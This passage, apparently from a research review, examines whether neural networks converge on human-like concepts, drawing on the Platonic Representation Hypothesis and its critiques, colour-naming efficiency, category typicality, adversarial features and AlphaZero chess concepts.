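Different senses limit what two learners can share. Let X_A and X_B be what they observe, and Z_A and Z_B their representations. By the data processing inequality,

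I(Z_A; Z_B) ≤ I(X_A; X_B).

A model given a caption and a model given a photograph cannot share more information about the scene than the caption and the photograph do.

Two learners that make the same observations can form summaries that share no information if their goals differ. Suppose that a robin, a penguin, a bat and a trout are equally common. One learner predicts only whether an animal can fly, so it groups the robin with the bat and the penguin with the trout. Another predicts only whether an animal has feathers, so it groups the robin with the penguin and the bat with the trout. Each summary holds one bit about the animal, but knowing one doesn't help predict the other. If both learners have to answer both questions, each must tell all four animals apart, and they share two bits. Broad training should therefore make learners more alike, provided that their tasks overlap and they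 have enough capacity. A learner that can store only one bit has to neglect one of the questions, and two such learners may neglect different ones.

Learners are most likely to share information that many separate observations reveal, as with natural latents. Suppose a trait has two equally likely values, and each cue indicates the right one 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other cues. Two learners who each see a different cue will agree 68 per cent of the time. If each sees five different cues and goes with the majority, they will agree 89 per cent of the time, and with eleven cues each, 98 per cent.

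By these standards, "tree" should be easy to share. Trunks, branches, leaves and shade occur together, so each is evidence that something is a tree, and knowing that it is a tree helps to predict the rest. Photographs and texts both contain this information. There is less reason to expect agreement about whether a tall shrub is a tree, because the cues conflict.

Colours vary continuously, so a word such as "blue" doesn't correspond to a distinct cluster. Engineers design cameras and screens to suit human eyes, so a network trained on photographs receives roughly the same colour information as people and should represent the same colours as similar. But the boundary between blue and green depends on how finely a language divides colours, so a network should share that boundary only if it learns from speakers of the language.

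Some texture patterns are too faint for people to notice, yet help predict what a photograph shows. A classifier receives the exact pixel values, so a sufficient representation must include any such pattern that adds information about the label. Networks trained on similar photographs should share these patterns with each other but not with people.

A language model has to predict what people will call fair, whereas people also use moral concepts such as fairness to decide what to do and whom to blame. Suppose half of all writers call equal pay fair, and the other half call pay based on output fair. Each writer may apply only one of these standards, but the model needs both to predict what people write, along with any clues about which kind of writer produced the text. The model should therefore have information about how people use the word, but it does not have to judge actions by any one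 person's standard.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Images and texts are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on them learn to represent the reality that produced them. The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

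Their mathematical argument concerns a network that learns which observations occur close together in time. After perfect training, the inner product of the representations of two observations a and b is

f(a) · f(b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] + constant.

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which is positive when they occur together more often than by chance. Its values for every b determine how likely each b is to occur near a, so f(a) is a sufficient statistic of a for nearby observations. The inner products also determine the arrangement of all the representations up to rotation and reflection, which is much stronger than agreement up to an invertible relabelling.

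To extend the result from one sense to several, Huh and colleagues assume that each event produces exactly one observation in each sense, and that each observation comes from exactly one event. The pointwise mutual information between two images is then the same as between their captions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this assumption makes the statistics of every sense identical from the start. The assumption fails for ordinary captions, since "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that, conversely, no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two inputs share limits how similar their representations can become, which agrees with the inequality above.

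The main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, the researchers found the ten most similar images according to a vision network, and for its caption, the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the average share of the ten images whose captions are among the ten captions. Better language models tended to score higher, as did better vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks also resembled each other more than the weaker ones did.

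The highest score between vision and language, however, was about 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference is noise or a sign that the networks represent the world differently.

### Neighbours, distances and sample size

Some measures of similarity rise as networks get larger, even when the networks have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes. Measures that use all the numerical similarities between samples tend to increase with the ratio of neurons to samples. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score.

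To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which image, found the best match again, repeated this many times, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

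In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, they linked all the items into a single tree with the smallest possible total link length, then counted the links that two networks shared. This measure also rose with the networks' ability after the correction for chance. When they required the shared links to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

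The stricter tests require very close matches, though. At the middle of three settings, a shared link whose length differs by 1 per cent between the networks counts for only 0.37 of a full match, and one that differs by 10 per cent counts for almost nothing. Two networks could therefore fail this test even if their distances were roughly similar.

The number of images matters more. In a sample of 1,024, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two networks can agree on them just because the sample contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million captioned images.

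| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 images | Score with 15 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

With more images to choose from, a vision network might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption with one about the same make. Two vision networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when compared with each other on the larger collections, so a larger sample does not force the score towards zero. The agreement between vision and language remained stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the collection. The original test used ten neighbours among 1,024 images, also about 1 per cent, so it measured agreement on broad groups.

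This narrows Gröger and colleagues' finding, because their "local" neighbourhoods were the same size. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that two representations that agree on neighbours at every scale also agree on every comparison of the form "is A closer to B or to C?". Agreement at one scale is a much weaker condition.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the rise in agreement as ability increases had levelled off. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the original study's models predicted newer models' scores less accurately than the newer models' average score did. Caption quality affects the relationship between ability and agreement. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on several collections of captioned images. The correlation between general knowledge and agreement with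 a vision network was 0.46 for short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed, human-written ones. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a test of mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with agreement, which fits the condition that sharing requires overlapping tasks.

Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours in samples of 1,024, so their results support the trend only for broad groups. Separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 on the better captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The separately trained vision and language models also scored higher than the two halves of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, so a high score is not the same as an ability to translate between images and text.

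Noise in the captions also lowers the score. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats CKA as the product of the agreement between the networks' average representations of each scene and each network's reliability, which is how consistently it represents different observations of the same scene. For example, if the underlying agreement is 0.8 and the two reliability factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the measured score is 0.36. A language model could therefore appear to diverge from vision networks because it responds strongly to wording. In two data sets, correcting for reliability changed the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with size.

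Koepke and colleagues tested whether missing detail in captions explains the remaining difference between language and vision networks. They gave language models captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement with vision networks stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It was then 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision networks when measured by CKA, which gives most weight to the broadest differences among the photographs. It was only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by ranking all pairs of photographs by similarity. But it was 77 to 85 per cent by the same ranking measure within single categories, so agreement does not simply fall as comparisons become finer.

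All these scores compare how networks arrange their representations, and minimality doesn't determine that arrangement. Two networks can therefore have the same information about a scene and still get low scores. Two language models with identical predictions must have linearly related final vectors, but this isn't guaranteed for a language model and a vision network, because they predict different things.

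*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also cautions that some of the reported agreement may come from spurious correlations, and argues for testing representations through the tasks they support. Shuffling the captions controls for chance matches, but not for quirks that images and captions from the internet share.

### Colour words near an information limit

The best evidence that people summarise anything efficiently comes from how they name colours. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) analysed how speakers of American English and 110 languages of non-industrialised societies named the same 330 colour chips. They treated naming as a game in which a speaker sees a chip, has a slightly imprecise colour in mind and chooses a word, and a listener infers the colour from that word. The complexity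 of a vocabulary is the information its words carry about the chip, and its accuracy is the information they carry about the colour in the speaker's mind. The information bottleneck gives the greatest possible accuracy at each level of complexity.

All the languages lay close to this limit. Their average deviation was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of colour terms. Each language also resembled an artificial vocabulary optimal for a particular value of β, the weight given to accuracy. The average difference was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the earlier theory. Small changes in β alone produced vocabularies that divided the colours quite differently. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) found that Dutch and French names for household containers are also nearly optimal, even though the categories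 overlap and speakers are inconsistent.

This supports the second half of the fourth premise, that people summarise efficiently, but such a vocabulary is far from sufficient. Identifying one of 330 equally likely chips takes 8.4 bits, and eleven colour words can convey at most 3.5. Languages that make different trade-offs can all reach the limit of efficiency and still have different colour concepts, so near-optimal compression does not guarantee that even people share concepts. The calculation also assumes a standard model of human colour perception, so it shows only how efficiently people put the colours they see into words.

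Networks can develop vocabularies similar to human ones without copying them. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game in which one had to communicate a colour to another. The networks' codes balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This depended on the networks having to use discrete symbols. The layers inside a network normally pass on continuous numbers, so they largely lack the pressure that makes colour words efficient.

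Language models are not trained on such a game, but their training text includes what people write about colours. Huh and colleagues report that models trained only on text arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours, and that a layout based on which colours occur together in photographs is similar. This matches the prediction that different learners should represent the same colours as similar.

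The boundaries between colour words vary more. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky asked language models to name colours in English. The models differed widely in how many distinctions they made and how closely they matched English speakers. Larger models trained to follow instructions did better. In an earlier version of the work, *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched English speakers well, while Llama 3.3 70B used an efficient but simpler system.

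To test whether the models were only repeating English, Imel and Zaslavsky gave them random systems of made-up colour words. A model learned from a few examples, then named other colours, and its answers became the examples for the next round. Over many rounds, the systems became more efficient, as they do when people do the same task. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of trade-offs found in human languages. The other models ended up with systems that made few distinctions. The made-up words make simple copying unlikely, but the models may have learned a preference for efficient systems from people's writing about colours in many languages.

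### Categories, typical members and odd ones out

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on how people sort 1,049 items into 34 categories and how typical they find each item. People consider a robin, for example, a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers grouped the models' representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the best layers scored about 0.55 on average. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

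Typicality was much harder to find. Shani and colleagues measured how similar a model's representation of each item, such as "robin", was to its representation of the category name, such as "bird". The correlation between this similarity and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. This simple measure does not track typicality well, but the models could still represent typicality in another way.

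Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress more aggressively than people, who accept less efficient categories to keep richer meaning. They score each grouping by adding its complexity to its spread, the average squared distance of items from the centre of their group. Model clusters always scored lower, which is better, than human categories.

The comparison favours the models by design, because the distances come from the model's own representations and the clustering method chooses groups to minimise the spread within each group. For example, if a model places four items at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, the method groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11.

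| Grouping | Complexity | Spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's clusters: 0 with 1, 10 with 11 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| A person's categories: 0 with 10, 1 with 11 | 1 bit | 25 | 26 |

Both groupings compress the four items equally. The person's total is higher only because the person judges different items to be similar, and measuring distance by human judgments could reverse the result. The finding is therefore better evidence that people and models disagree about similarity than that models compress more.

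Models look more like people when they are asked for judgments than when their representations are measured. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million judgments about which of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, was the odd one out. The judgments of a language model and of a model that also takes images could each be summarised by 66 dimensions, many of which people could interpret, and objects clustered by meaning much as they do for people. The models may not reach these judgments the way people do, since their training text contains a great deal about how people classify objects.

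*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of question to find where image networks differ from people. Each set of three images showed very different things, members of one category, or two members of a category and one outsider. The table shows how often networks chose the same image as most people. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

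| Images compared | Before training on human similarity | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks largely shared people's category boundaries but not the relations people see between categories. One standard classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the extra training, it placed them near other animals. Training on labels alone does little to produce this grouping, because a representation can be sufficient for the separate labels "lizard" and "fern" without recording that a lizard is more like a dog than like a fern. People need that relation for other predictions, such as whether a thing will move.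 Broader training alone did not remove the difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better image networks, but did worse than those with the extra training.

Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a linear transformation of one network's representations to a set of human similarity judgments. On new questions, the transformed representations agreed with people 61.7 per cent of the time, out of a possible 66.7, which is about 85 per cent of the way from guessing to the maximum. So the network already contained most of the information needed to judge similarity as people do, in a form that a linear transformation could extract, although the distances between its original representations did not reflect it. The researchers then used the transformed network to generate judgments about many more images and trained other networks on those judgments.

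In 32 of 40 tests, the extra training also made networks better at recognising new categories from one example each. It helped them cope with unusual images too. This suggests that the human way of relating categories is useful for learning about the world and not just a habit of people, as the hypothesis of natural abstractions would predict.

Comparisons with the brain suggest that networks may share only a small part of their representations with people. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for dimensions that recur across image networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that most networks had in common matched human brain scans best. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly lowered its similarity to the brain. However, brain scans average the activity of many neurons, so they may miss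 finer similarities that need more dimensions. Herbst and colleagues similarly found that about 100 dimensions, out of the 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models, held most of the agreement between vision and language.

How well networks agree with people can also depend on the stage of processing. *MAME*, which uses human feedback to study which changes to an image people fail to notice, found that people and networks agreed well on high-level features but differed in low-level processing. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that the layer that best matches human behaviour is the last one in convolutional networks, but a middle one in transformers trained on images with captions. A comparison that uses only one layer can therefore miss a similarity elsewhere in the network.

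### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Researchers can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that people see no difference. The altered images are called adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that many of these changes alter real evidence about the label. On this view, networks use faint patterns in photographs because those patterns predict the label, even on new images.

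To test this, they took photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, altered each one slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a different class chosen at random, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look meaningless; a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these photographs still classified 63 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly, where guessing gives 10 per cent. It could have learned this only from the faint patterns, because everything a person could see in the training photographs was unrelated to the labels.

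In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled as one other animal. A network that learned to rely on the visible features would therefore misclassify ordinary photographs. The new network still classified 44 per cent of them correctly.

A small calculation shows why low loss favours such patterns. Suppose a photograph belongs to one of two equally common classes. Its visible shape indicates the right class 90 per cent of the time, and a faint pattern does so 80 per cent of the time, independently of the shape once the class is known. Adding the pattern does not improve on the 90 per cent accuracy of using the shape alone, because the shape is the better guide whenever the two conflict. But someone who also uses the pattern can tell when to be more or less confident, and ignoring it raises the average log loss by 0.10 bits per photograph. A representation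 that is sufficient for the class probabilities must therefore include the pattern, even though the pattern never changes the best guess.

Unlike shortcuts that hold only in a particular data set, these patterns also predict the labels of new photographs from the same source. They confirm both halves of the prediction. New networks can learn the patterns that an earlier network used, which helps to explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. People do not use these patterns because they do not perceive them. In this case, approximating the minimal sufficient statistic more closely makes a network less like a person. But a network that uses these faint patterns may also represent concepts that people share, such as the shape of a dog.

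### Chess concepts that people could learn

In chess, a program and a human player see the same board and have the same goal, so a difference in senses cannot explain a difference in concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for strategic ideas in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. They searched for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did and if it was teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the network improved by studying examples of it.

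Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and tried to solve new ones. All four did better on the new positions. Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect, and practice may explain part of it. The improvement does not show that the players formed the same concepts as AlphaZero, since different ideas can lead to the same move.

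The result is still evidence against a simple reading of the fourth premise. People had played chess for centuries and had strong reasons to find any concept that helps to win, yet they had apparently missed some. The likely reasons are limited capacity and experience, since a player has far less computing power and time than AlphaZero had. But because the board contains all the necessary information, people could learn to use at least some of what they had missed. They could not learn to use a pattern in a photograph that is too faint for them to see, however long they studied, unless an instrument made it visible.

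### Present, easy to read and used

The claim that a network has a human concept can mean three things. The network's activations may contain the information needed to apply the concept. That information may also be in a form that a simple readout, such as a linear probe, can recover. Or the network may use the concept as people do when it judges similarity, learns from examples or decides what to do.

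Sufficiency for a suitable target guarantees only that a representation contains the relevant information, which the pixels of a photograph also contain. The information was easier to extract from the image networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested, where a linear transformation recovered most human judgments of similarity. But the networks did not use this information as people do until the researchers trained them to. A network can also match human answers without using a concept as people do. For example, a language model can predict what people say about fairness without applying fairness to its own actions.

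| Concept | Prediction | Information present | Simple form | Used as people use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and other everyday objects | Broad categories shared, fine similarities less so | Yes, in image and language models | Largely, after a linear transformation | Partly: similar category boundaries, but different judgments of similarity |
| Colour words | Similarities shared, boundaries dependent on language | Yes, even in models trained only on text | Yes, the layout resembles human perception | Varies: some models name colours like English speakers, others make fewer distinctions |
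| Faint pixel patterns | Shared among networks but not with people | Yes, in image classifiers | New networks can learn them, but simple readouts are untested | No, people cannot see them |
| Fairness and other moral concepts | Information about usage, but not necessarily the same role in decisions | Not tested in these studies | Not tested | Not tested |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Learnable by people, but possibly missing from human play | Yes, in AlphaZero | Yes, as directions in its activations | Not at first, but grandmasters chose better moves after studying examples |
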